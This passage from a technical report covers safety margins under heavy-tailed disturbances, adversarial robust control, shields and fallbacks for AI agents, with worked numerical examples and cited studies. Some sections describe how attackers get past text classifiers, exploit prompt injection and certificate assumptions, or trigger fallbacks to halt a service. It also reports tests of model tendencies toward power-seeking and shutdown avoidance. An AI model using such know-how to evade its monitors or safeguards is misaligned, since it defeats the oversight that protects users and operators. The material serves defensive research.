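| 0.1% | 5.9 | 31.6 | 999 |
| 0.001% | 27.7 | 316 | 99,999 |

Ye and Tang describe the variance method as invalid for heavy-tailed disturbances, which is true if the variance is infinite. But both of their simulations use a tail index of 3, where the variance is finite and the inequality still holds, so the method would be too cautious there. The variance would also be hard to estimate, because a few extreme records dominate the estimate when the index is below 4.

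In the scenario approach, the controller must plan to stay within the limits for every disturbance in a sample. If it covers the largest of n independent samples, the next disturbance will be larger with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. A sample of 1,000 is therefore too small to support a target of 1 in 100,000. Being 95% confident of meeting that target would take about 300,000 samples. Ye and Tang add that averages over samples may never converge if the mean is infinite. This affects estimates of average cost but not the share of samples that break a limit, which always converges.

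Conformal prediction, used earlier to set a camera monitor's alarm threshold, ranks a new disturbance among recorded ones. Its guarantee holds under heavy tails because the method uses only the order of the values. However, the guarantee is only an average over all the sets of records a designer might have collected. With 999 records and a target of 0.1%, the margin is the largest recorded value. For the Student-t disturbance, the right margin is 5.9 standard deviations, but the largest recorded value lies between about 4 and 16 standard deviations in nine sets out of ten.

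Extreme value theory lets a designer set a margin for failure probabilities too small to estimate from the data alone, because it assumes a shape for the tail. If that shape is wrong, more computing power will not reveal the error, and the designer may have no records of disturbances large enough to test the assumption.

### When one shock causes several violations

A large shock can keep a system over its limit for several steps, so violations arrive in clusters. The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this clustering. The average cluster lasts 1/θ steps, and violations occur separately when θ = 1.

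For a gap that shrinks to a fraction c of its size at each step, Ye and Tang's general formula reduces to

θ = 1 − c^α.

With α = 3 and a correction that closes half the gap each minute, θ is 0.875 and clusters last 1.1 minutes on average. If the correction closed only a tenth of the gap each minute, θ would be 0.27 and clusters would last 3.7 minutes on average.

Over N steps with a failure rate of ε each, the expected Nε violations form about θNε clusters. The chance of at least one cluster is therefore about 1 − exp(−θNε). To bring this chance down to ε, each step has to meet the stricter level

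ε* = −ln(1 − ε) / (θN).

Suppose the allowed probability of failure over N = 20 steps is ε = 0.01, and the extremal index is θ = 0.5. If each step had a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one cluster of failures would be 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. To keep that chance at 1%, the per-step rate must fall to 0.01005 / 10 = 0.001005, or about 0.1%. With a tail index of 3, this makes the margin 2.15 times as wide.

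Ye and Tang's formula implies that treating violations as independent overstates how often such episodes occur, although they write that it understates their frequency. If violations were independent (θ = 1), the predicted chance in this example would be 18% instead of 9.5%, and the corrected margin would be 2.7 times the original instead of 2.15. The uncorrected margin is too small because it limits the risk at each step rather than over the whole horizon, and clustering reduces the correction needed.

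The result also covers only one horizon. A task of 2,000 steps contains 100 horizons of 20 steps, so the chance of at least one cluster is about 63%. To limit that chance to 1%, the designer would have to set N to 2,000, which requires about ten times the original margin. The formula counts clusters, so a shock that keeps the system over the limit for an hour counts the same as one that keeps it there for a single step.

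### Two simulations

Ye and Tang tested their margins on two chemical reactors in series, with Student-t disturbances of index 3. The temperature of the second reactor had to stay less than 2 units above its normal value. The controller was set to reach 3 units above normal, so it constantly pushed the temperature toward the limit. The target failure rate was 0.1% per step.

Over 40,000 steps, a controller without a margin broke the limit 48% of the time. A margin based on a normal distribution reduced this to 0.72%, about seven times the target. A margin based on extreme value theory came close to the target, at 0.11%, but it kept the temperature 7.06 units below the limit on average, compared with 3.64 for the normal margin. When the target was 1%, assuming a normal distribution did much less harm: the violation rate was 1.52 times the target with the normal margin and 0.97 times with the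 extreme value margin.

The estimated θ was 0.92. For a horizon of 12 steps, the correction lowered the level for each step to 0.0091% and the chance of a violation within the horizon from 1.2% to 0.15%, still above the 0.1% target. Almost all of this improvement came from accounting for 12 steps instead of one, because treating every violation as separate would have given nearly the same level, 0.0083%.

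In the other simulation, a wheeled robot had to pass an obstacle while staying outside a safe boundary. The table covers 300 runs per controller, and a negative margin means the robot crossed the boundary.

| Controller | Runs that crossed the boundary | Average smallest margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 100% | −0.77 m | −1.37 m |
| Normal distribution | 32.3% | 0.02 m | −0.73 m |
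| Extreme value theory | 3.0% | 0.22 m | −0.42 m |
| The same, corrected for clustering | 2.7% | 0.29 m | −0.30 m |

The first controller ignored the obstacle, so we can learn little about margins from its result. The fall from 32.3% to 3.0% is convincing. The further fall to 2.7% is a difference of one run (eight instead of nine) and could easily be chance, although the average and worst margins also improved.

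None of the controllers came near 0.1% on this measure. The target applied to each step, not to a whole run, and the controller re-estimated the tail at every step from a new, finite set of simulated disturbances.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that disturbances are independent, but Priore and colleagues note that a faulty thruster or changing engine temperature can affect many steps at once. In their model, all the disturbances share one random scale. A large total then comes from an extreme value of that scale, which makes all the disturbances large together, and not from a single shock. With an index of 3, a large total over 12 uncorrected steps is about 42 times as likely as a single shock of that size, compared with 12 times if the disturbances are independent. A software agent faces the same problem when an outage delays every request for an hour.

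The formula for θ also assumes that extreme disturbances all push the system in one fixed direction. Ye and Tang's simulations do not satisfy this assumption, because they disturb each state variable separately. Ye and Tang therefore estimate θ from the times between violations instead of using the formula. The margin for a single step does not depend on the fixed-direction assumption.

Estimating the margin and θ requires enough extreme events. Ye and Tang could generate 20,000 simulated errors from the true distribution for the reactors, but an operator has only existing records.

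The proofs cover linear systems. The robot's controller replaced the true dynamics with a new linear approximation at every step, and Ye and Tang leave proving that the tail index and clustering carry over to future work. A limit on the size of actions also makes the system nonlinear, as it did for indirect feedback. If 5 million arrives when the currency balance is 8.5 million, the agent needs four minutes to get back below 10 million. Larger shocks cause longer violations, which the formula for θ does not predict.

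### What remains after a shock exceeds the margin

Ye and Tang do not prove recursive feasibility. Their controller plans from the measured state and has hard limits on its actions, so a large enough shock can leave it without a plan that respects the margin. In the simulations, they let the plan enter the margin at a heavy penalty, a form of the constraint relaxation described earlier. The controller then always has an action, but the failure rate is no longer guaranteed.

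A wider margin does not necessarily make this rarer. In the currency example, an agent that always holds as much as the monitor permits runs out of permitted trades whenever more currency arrives in a minute than it can sell. But with a wider margin, the balance is more likely to still be below the actual limit of 10 million when that happens.

The margin also controls how often the system exceeds its limit, but not by how much. With a normal distribution and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the average breach in this example is about 70,000 dollars. With the Student-t distribution and the wider margin it requires, breaches are equally frequent but average 750,000 dollars. A designer has to prepare a fallback for breaches of that size, such as an agreement with a bank to buy the excess currency immediately.

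### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Researchers have applied extreme value theory to language models, mostly to predict how likely a rare behaviour is. A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply if someone asks it thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates.

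The extrapolation assumes that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for the worst query in 100 (a probability of 2 in a billion) and 10 for the worst in 1,000 (0.005%). Continuing the pattern gives probabilities of 0.7% for the worst query in 10,000 and 8% for the worst in 100,000, so developers can use a small test to anticipate a behaviour that never occurred in it.

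Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended situations, and they did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

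In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in the method. They used it to predict the chance that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this happens when the tail is heavier than the method assumes, or when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears later.

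An agent that moves through small simulated mazes illustrates how a test set can miss rare inputs. About 0.15% of the mazes contained many traps. A test set of 96 mazes usually included none of these, while 1,920 later mazes included about three. Extrapolating from ordinary mazes could not have revealed the trap-filled ones. Schwarzer and Niekum trained the agent to fail more predictably, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and made the agent's worst failures less severe. That training needs examples of the rare mazes, so it would not help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

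Harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that chance before and after such changes. For one question, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They tested single questions and left agents to future work.

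*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits tail risk for agents that use tools. Before each step, its safeguard samples several possible outcomes, gives each a risk score and averages the scores with extra weight on the worst. It then checks that this average fits within a risk budget for the whole task. With Llama 3 70B as the agent, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 87.75% to 43.5%, and that of another from 45.5% to 13.95%.

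The safeguard does not extrapolate beyond its samples, so it will probably miss an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 tries. It also compares the remaining risk budget only with the risk of the next step. As the three-step task showed earlier, a shield that does this can use up the budget it should have reserved for its fallback.

### The size of losses from agent errors

There is little evidence on how large AI agents' errors can become. None of the studies below fits a tail index to losses caused by these agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that no record of settled insurance claims for such losses exists yet, and instead calculate losses from simulated customers and written rules.

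Incident collections mostly rate severity on a scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose ratings only rank severity. A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2, but not by any known factor, so nobody can calculate a tail index from the ratings. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports that 65.1% of the coding agents' failures during bug fixing fell into the two most severe levels. Those levels also only rank severity, and users are probably more likely to report serious failures.

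Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that the largest losses per incident are growing. Their examples range from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false search results. They reasonably conclude, though not from measurement, that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control them.

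The closest numbers come from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied more than 150 incidents that each hit at least two organisations. They found that a power law was plausible and that incidents ten times as large were five to seven times rarer. This corresponds to a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85, which would make the mean infinite if the pattern continued forever. The world economy is finite, so the pattern must end somewhere, but within the observed range the largest incidents would dominate the total.

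These figures use the number of victims, weighted by year, as a proxy for money, and they are not specific to AI agents. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) also reports that losses from cryptocurrency systems follow a power law. However, the test it cites as confirmation has a p-value below 0.001, which would normally count against the fit.

With so little data, a designer should not rely on an estimated tail index for an agent's errors. An enforced cap on the damage from a single action, like the enforced bounds suggested earlier, is safer because it cuts off the tail of the damage distribution for each action, which feedback cannot do. The designer still has to limit how many actions the agent can take before someone intervenes, because a thousand permitted payments can add up to the loss the cap was meant to prevent.

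## Keeping a fallback against an adversary

Margins calculated from past records assume that future disturbances will come from the same source, and an adversary breaks that assumption. If no payment above 1 million dollars has arrived in 100,000 minutes, a designer can conclude that ordinary customers rarely make one, but can't use the record to predict the most a hostile customer will send tomorrow. Tail estimates, scenario samples and conformal prediction all rely on the same assumption, so they fail against an adversary too.

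An adversary can also choose the order of the disturbances. Suppose the currency agent trades up to 1 million a minute to bring its balance back towards zero, and each minute there is one payment of 1.1 million, in or out. If the directions are random, the payments mostly cancel out. Starting from zero, the balance can pass the 10 million limit within 91 minutes only if all 91 payments go the same way, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷. An adversary who always pays in pushes the balance past the limit in 91 minutes.

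### The game between the shield and the adversary

Control theorists model this situation as a game. At each step, the shield observes the state and commits to an action, and the adversary then picks a disturbance from a set W specified by the designer. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, assume that the shield can observe the current state but not the coming disturbance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, also let the adversary see the shield's action before responding. Seeing the action makes no difference to a guarantee that must cover every disturbance in W, because the guarantee must hold against the worst response whether the adversary picks it deliberately or by chance.

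Moving second is still an advantage. If the currency agent could see each payment before trading, it could offset any payment of up to 1 million and keep its balance at zero. Because it has to trade first, each payment moves the balance by the full amount before the agent can respond.

Let X be the states within the limits. The recursion for the safe set is

C₀ = X,

Cₖ₊₁ = { x in X : some permitted u keeps f(x, u, w) in Cₖ for every w in W }.

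Cₖ contains the states from which the shield can stay within the limits for k steps, whatever the adversary does. Each set lies inside the one before. If the sets stop shrinking, the final set is the safe set for this game. From any state in it, some action leads back into it after every possible disturbance, so a shield that starts there and picks such actions has recursive feasibility. If some Cₖ is empty, no policy can guarantee staying within the limits for k steps from any starting state.

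When the number of states is finite, a program can find the lost states by working outwards from the harmful ones. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses this standard method. The program first marks every harmful state as lost. It then marks any state where the adversary moves next and at least one move leads to a lost state, and any state where the defender moves next and every move leads to a lost state. It repeats this second step until it finds no new lost states.

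Suppose the seller in the shopping-cart example can raise one price by ten dollars, once, before checkout. This would put ReGuard's final cart over budget, so that cart is lost if the seller has not yet used the increase. Working backwards shows that ReGuard's cart was already lost after the first removal, because the final pair was the only affordable one left. GPT-4o's cart was not lost before its last removal, because removing the 23.95 item would have left a pair costing at most 41.46 even after the increase.

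### How much disturbance a shield can withstand

For the currency system, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, the recursion is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the agent trade at most 1 per step, let the limit be |x| ≤ L, and let each disturbance be at most b. A trade is safe for one step if it leaves the balance within L − b. The agent can achieve this from any balance within L − b + 1, so C₁ contains the states with

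|x| ≤ min(L, L − b + 1).

If b is at most 1, C₁ equals C₀ and the set never shrinks. If b is greater than 1, every round removes b − 1 from each end until nothing is left. The agent can therefore hold the balance within the limit indefinitely only if each disturbance is at most 1, the same as its largest trade. (This assumes that L is at least 1.)

The adversary can force a breach within k steps if

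b > (L + k − 1) / k.

With a limit of 10, this takes 10 steps for b = 2, 91 steps for b = 1.1 and 901 steps for b = 1.01. Doubling the limit to 20 raises the number of steps for b = 1.1 from 91 to 191, so a wider limit delays the breach but can't prevent it.

Trodden and colleagues derive conditions of this kind for any linear system with limits on its state, its actions and its disturbances. They look at one direction of movement at a time. Let λ be the factor by which a deviation in that direction grows in one step if nobody corrects it, c the largest correction the actions allow, and L and b the sizes of the limit and the disturbance in that direction. For positive λ and symmetric limits, no policy can hold the state if

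b > c / λ, when λ ≥ 1,

b > c + (1 − λ)L, when λ < 1.

Both conditions assume that λL is greater than c. When λ is at least 1, the shield needs a correction of at least λb, because it can respond to a disturbance only one step later, when the deviation has grown to that size. When λ is below 1, the deviation also shrinks without the shield, by (1 − λ)L per step at the edge of the permitted range, which helps the shield.

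The table applies the formulas to a one-dimensional system with a limit of 10 and corrections of at most 1.

| Growth factor λ | A deviation left alone | Largest disturbance a policy can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% per step | 2.00 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Grows by 20% per step | 0.83 |
| 2 | Doubles | 0.50 |

Even below the threshold, some states within the limits can be unsafe. With λ = 1.2 and disturbances of up to 0.5, the safe set extends only from −2.5 to 2.5, because beyond that the deviation grows faster than the shield can correct it.

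One of the numerical examples that Trodden and colleagues give has two state variables, which must stay within ±5 and ±2. The action can range from −0.5 to 1, and the disturbance can change each variable by up to α. The growth factors are 1.2 and −1.5, where the minus sign means that the deviation switches sides at every step. In the direction that belongs to 1.2, an action can move the state by at most 0.441 and a disturbance by up to 1.285α. No policy can therefore hold the limits if

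α > 0.441 / (1.2 × 1.285) ≈ 0.286.

The corresponding formula for −1.5 gives 0.533. The slower-growing deviation sets the lower threshold here because the actions are weak in that direction compared with the disturbance.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a disturbance below 0.286 can still defeat every policy. In this example, the actions are twice as strong in one direction as in the other, and the published formula uses the stronger direction. Applying the recursion to both directions together amounts to using their average, 0.331, which lowers the threshold to about 0.215. Disturbances between 0.215 and 0.286 therefore also defeat every policy.

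These conditions hold even if the operator detects the attack, as Trodden and colleagues point out. Even if the currency agent identifies the sender and the motive, the balance will still pass the limit if 1.1 million arrives every minute and the agent can sell only 1 million. Detection helps only if it leads to a response that changes these rates. The company could block the sender, which reduces b, or arrange for a bank to buy larger amounts, which increases c. A designer has to set up such responses in advance and account for the time they take, because until they work the shield cannot guarantee that the balance will stay within the limit.

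### A limit on the adversary's total effort

A limit on each disturbance lets the adversary push at full strength forever, yet does not allow a single larger push. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the total instead. They call their measure of safety a Least-Effort Adversarial Potential. For a given fallback, it is the smallest total effort that would cause harm while the fallback is in control:

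J(x₀) = min ∫ ℓ(dₜ) dt, over all disturbances that lead from x₀ to harm.

Here dₜ is the disturbance at time t, and ℓ measures its effort, for instance as its size or squared size. If J(x₀) is at least D, the fallback keeps the system safe against every sequence of disturbances whose total effort is below D, because causing harm would take a total effort of at least D.

The simplest shield based on this lets the agent act while J is above D and uses the fallback otherwise. Suppose an adversary with a total effort below D caused harm. J is zero in a harmful state, so there must have been a last moment when J equalled D. From then on the fallback was in control, and causing harm would have taken at least D more effort, but the adversary had less than D in total.

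In the currency example, effort is the amount of money paid in. The cheapest way to push a positive balance of x million over the limit is to send 10 − x million at once, before the agent can sell, so J = 10 − x. If the budget is D = 3 million, the agent can trade freely up to a balance of 7 million, and above that the shield sells. A single payment of 2.9 million then takes the balance to 9.9 million at most. Assuming that each payment is at most 1 million would not have covered this case. However, a steady inflow of 1 million a minute uses up the budget in three minutes, even though the agent could offset it indefinitely.

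The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states, since it counts only the effort spent after J last equalled D. If the adversary sends 2.9 million, waits while the agent sells back down to 7 million, and sends another 2.9 million, the total is well over budget but the balance still stays below 10 million. To break the guarantee, an adversary has to spend the whole budget before the system recovers. This stronger result matters for a service that runs for months, because ordinary customers' payments also count as effort and would eventually exceed any fixed total.

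So and colleagues also describe a shield that tracks the effort the adversary has used so far, A, and requires only that J stay at or above D − A. Once the adversary has used 2 of the 3 million, this shield lets the balance rise to 9 million. It restricts the agent less, but it needs a reliable measurement of every disturbance, and its guarantee ends permanently when the adversary has used the whole budget.

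Computing J exactly is hard for most systems, so So and colleagues train one neural network to find cheap ways of causing harm and another to act as the fallback. They compared the result with several shields, including one trained to withstand any disturbance up to a fixed size:

- A simulated car had to reach a goal past an obstacle while random errors disturbed its steering. Among settings that kept at least 95% of runs safe, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the errors grew.
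- A simulated robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, which an adversary could briefly push towards it. LEAP-CBF gave the best combinations of safety and completed crossings. The fixed-size shield was unsafe when its bound was small and made little progress when the bound was large.
- Six simulated robots had to swap places while their motors responded with a delay that was absent in training. LEAP-CBF coped best as the delay increased.
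- A real four-legged robot had to walk through four waypoints in 30 seconds while a small drone made random turns towards it. LEAP-CBF had the highest safety rate and got closest to the final waypoint.

These tests support LEAP-CBF as a practical shield more than they support its guarantee. They used random steering errors, delayed motors and a randomly turning drone, rather than an adversary looking for the easiest way to cause harm. The proofs also do not automatically extend to the learned estimate of J, as So and colleagues acknowledge. If the training misses an easy way to cause harm, the estimate is too high and the fallback may start too late.

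### Fallbacks trained against a learned adversary

A similar approach keeps a fixed bound on each disturbance and trains the fallback against an opponent that learns to defeat it. Oh and colleagues start from an exact equation for the worst-case margin V:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) },

where g(x) is the present distance from harm and d is the disturbance. V is the smallest distance from harm that the best fallback can maintain against the worst adversary, and the safe set contains the states where V is at least zero.

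The shield permits an action only if at least a chosen share of the current margin, say 90%, would remain after the worst disturbance. If several actions qualify, it takes the one closest to the agent's proposal. With the exact V, the best fallback action preserves the whole margin, so at least one action always qualifies in both the current state and the next, which proves recursive feasibility.

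Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a robot whose state consists of 36 numbers. Oh and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the margin, a fallback to increase it and an adversary to reduce it. An adversary trained against only one fallback may miss weaknesses in other behaviour, so they train it further against many different controllers.

In simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk while the adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons, at any point and in any direction. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this shield and in 16% of trials without one. A shield that used a learned fallback only at the last moment kept it safe in 38%, but switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress. The 50 successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate against this particular adversary is at most about 6%.

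Results against unfamiliar opponents are weaker. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of shield for a four-legged robot in a game where it has to reach a line, or stop an opponent from reaching one, without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They trained the shield against a learned adversary, then trained the robot to play with the shield in place. In simulated tournaments against other learned players, the robot avoided safety violations in 87.9% of games in one version of the game and 90.0% in the other. A real robot playing a human avoided them in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. The paper's theory assumes a perfect shield, which these robots clearly did not have.

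When the robot relies on camera images, even the range of possible disturbances has to come from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns a model to predict the results of its actions. An adversary picks the worst prediction from a set considered plausible. The researchers use conformal prediction to choose the set's size, since too large a set would make the robot refuse harmless actions. In tests with a real arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%. The set covers variation like that in the recorded data, such as unseen differences in weight or friction, so a person who wanted the robot to fail could cause a disturbance outside it.

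Surviving a learned adversary is weaker evidence of safety than a proof because the adversary may have missed the best attack. The true worst-case margin is the minimum over all disturbances, but a learned adversary finds the minimum only over those it has tried, which can be higher than the true margin but never lower. If the adversary defeats the fallback, the designer knows that the fallback is inadequate. Oh and colleagues prove that their constraint also covers small changes to the learned adversary, provided none of those changes would make it stronger. Their proof does not cover an adversary with a different strategy.

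Oh and colleagues also checked the training method on a pendulum, a system small enough for a computer to calculate the exact safe set and the worst disturbance against each shield. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one, and all 20 test runs were safe. This result supports the method, but an error in the 36-number problem could still go unnoticed.

### Permissions, classifiers and certificates for software agents

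A software agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers may follow a stranger's instructions. A designer should therefore count the agent's own tool calls among the adversary's moves. Taking a permission away from the agent then leaves the adversary with fewer moves. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the adversary this way never shrinks the set of states a defender can keep safe, and can enlarge it.

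Removing an option from an agent can make the system less safe if the fallback needs the same option. Suppose the agent and its fallback use the same bank login, and the designer removes the login's permission to make transfers. The agent can no longer send money to a criminal, but the fallback can no longer complete a transfer that is halfway between two banks. The fallback therefore needs its own permissions, which the agent cannot use.

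*SafeMCP* (2026) applies game theory to permissions that change as an agent works. At each step, a defender decides which tools the agent may use, and the agent then picks the call it considers most useful. The defender treats a state as unsafe if every action available from it leads to failure, so it has to act before the last safe action disappears. However, the game is based on a cooperative agent that pursues its task within the limits, and an agent under an attacker's influence may not behave that way.

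Revoking a permission blocks the call however the request is worded, as long as the software enforces the permission everywhere. A text classifier gives no comparable bound. If it catches 99% of harmful requests in a test, that rate applies to the test's mix of requests. An adversary who finds one request that the classifier misses can send it again and may then succeed almost every time. Classifiers are still useful for catching ordinary mistakes and careless attacks, but the safe-set calculation should assume that the adversary can get past them.

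The certificate that Baheri and Wei compute from logs already covers the worst possible agent. An attacker who only changes what the agent wants to do is therefore within its guarantee, which is consistent with the shield's success against prompt injection. An attacker who can influence what happens after a tool call is a different matter, and can break several assumptions:

- The probabilities of the outcomes stay the same as in the logs. An attacker can make a rare outcome happen every time.
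- The next state depends only on the current state and action. An attacker who watches the agent can respond to anything in its history.
- The environment treats every agent alike. An attacker can behave well towards one language model and badly towards its replacement.
- The designer has listed every possible outcome. An attacker can look for one that is missing.

In the earlier example, a harmful outcome that never occurred in 4,000 logged uses had an estimated worst-case probability of 3.2%. If an attacker controls that outcome, the right figure is 100%, and more logs of normal work would push the estimate further below that.

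A designer can repair most of this by treating every action whose result an outsider can influence as if it had too few logged uses, however much data exists. In the recursion, the worst-case average for such an action becomes

max V̄ₖ₋₁(s′), over all listed next states s′.

This removes the first three problems for those actions, because the calculation no longer depends on how often they occur. It can't supply a missing outcome. It also makes the shield forbid more, and if outsiders can influence nearly everything the agent does, the shield may permit only halting.

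### When an attacker wants the fallback to run

An attacker who wants to stop a service may only need to trigger the fallback, without causing the harm the shield was built to prevent. If the shield halts an agent for ten minutes after every alarm, someone can keep the agent halted all day by causing an alarm every ten minutes, even though the shield works as designed each time.

Proofs of safety do not rule this out, because a halted system counts as safe. Hsain and Almuhammadi tested their method on small computer networks under simulated attack. All five configurations had a defence that would always meet the safety requirement. But when learned attackers and defenders played within those rules, one layout kept an average of 80.7% of its computers clean and another only 22.7%, although the two scored nearly the same on the structural measures. In Wu and colleagues' trials against a human,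 one comparison robot had no safety violations in ten rounds as defender, but it never stopped the attacker.

The attacker can also choose when the fallback runs. If halting is dangerous only between a withdrawal and a deposit, the average risk of a halt may be very low, because the agent is rarely in that state. But the average doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can cause a halt at that moment. The designer should judge the fallback by its highest risk across the states where an outsider could trigger it, and either protect those states or give them a different fallback.

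Limiting how much of the service each alarm stops is better than making the shield ignore alarms after the first few, which would let an attacker switch off the protection. If a suspicious request freezes only the account it came from, an attacker with one account out of 1,000 can stop just 0.1% of the service. The shield can also return control automatically once the agent has an acceptable action again, so that an attacker has to keep up the attack to keep the service down. Where people review the alarms, limiting how many cases any one outside party can send them keeps the queue free for everyone else, provided the excess cases stay blocked while they wait.

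A designer should therefore set a limit on harm and a minimum level of service under attack, and calculate whether the fallback can meet both. Sometimes it can't. If the only safe response to a forged payment order is to stop all payments, the company must either accept some risk or accept that an attacker can stop its payments.

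## Testing a claim that a fallback is always available

Before an AI agent goes into service, someone, such as a manager, customer or regulator, has to accept or reject the developer's claim that a safe fallback will always be available. Nobody can test the claim in this form, because "always" could include states, outages and attacks that the developer never considered.

### What the claim has to state

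The agent that transfers money between two banks has a fallback that completes or reverses any unfinished transfer. A testable claim that this fallback is always available would include an entry for every row of this table.

| The claim must state | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | At most one unfinished transfer, of up to 10,000 dollars | The fallback fails from a state nobody tested |
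| Disturbances allowed | Either bank may take up to 30 seconds to answer | A longer outage leaves money in limbo |
| Time horizon | Tasks of up to 200 tool calls | A small risk per step adds up over a long task |
| Probability | The fallback fails in at most 1 in 10,000 calls | Nobody can tell whether the risk is acceptable |
| Confidence | 95%, based on 30,000 test calls | A lucky result from a small test looks like proof |
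| Delay | The transfer is complete or reversed within 2 minutes of the alarm | The harm occurs before the fallback finishes |
| Response outside these limits | The shield starts no new transfers and alerts the duty manager | The guarantee ends without anyone noticing |

The claim should state whether the probability of failure is per call or per task. If a fallback fails in 1 of 10,000 calls and the agent needs it once in 100 tasks, it fails in one task in a million.

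A developer with a mathematical proof can claim that the fallback never fails within the stated limits. The tests then have to check whether the real system meets the proof's assumptions, for example that it responds within the assumed times and that the recorded state includes everything that matters.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a fallback fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

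p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

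Smaller tests are easy to pass by luck. A fallback that fails once in 2,000 calls, five times the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial does fail, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same limit. A developer who discards each failed series and starts again will eventually get one with no failures, so the evaluator should ask for the results of every series.

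Only trials in which the agent needs its fallback test the claim that one is always available. If an agent completes 30,000 tasks and needs its fallback in 60 of them, seeing no failures shows only that the fallback fails less than 5% of the time it is needed. The 60 must include any case in which the monitor should have called the fallback but didn't, and each such case counts as a failure.

A test designed to cause faults does not always cause one. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, ran agents 450 times with software designed to make their tools fail. In 55 runs (12.2%), no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent answered without using a tool. Excluding these runs raised the measured drop in task score from 60% to 67%.

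The rule also requires independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. For example, in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran 1,000 fault-free operations through an agent's control software, and all succeeded. If the operations were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But they reused eight distinct proposals from language models. If repeating a proposal always gave the same result, there would be only eight independent trials, and the bound would be 31%.

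### When the agent and its fallback fail together

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and its fallback fails once in 100 calls. If these failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 100,000 tasks. If 10% of the agent's failures also disable the fallback, the probability is

0.001 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or about 1 in 9,000. Improving the fallback hardly helps, because even one that never failed for any other reason would leave the figure at 1 in 10,000. Reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% would bring it down to about 1 in 50,000.

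Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often describe it with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where a standard handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Some installations had no shared failures of a given type and others had many, so an average from elsewhere is a poor substitute for examining the actual system. These figures cover valves and sensors and do not show what β would be for an AI agent and its fallback.

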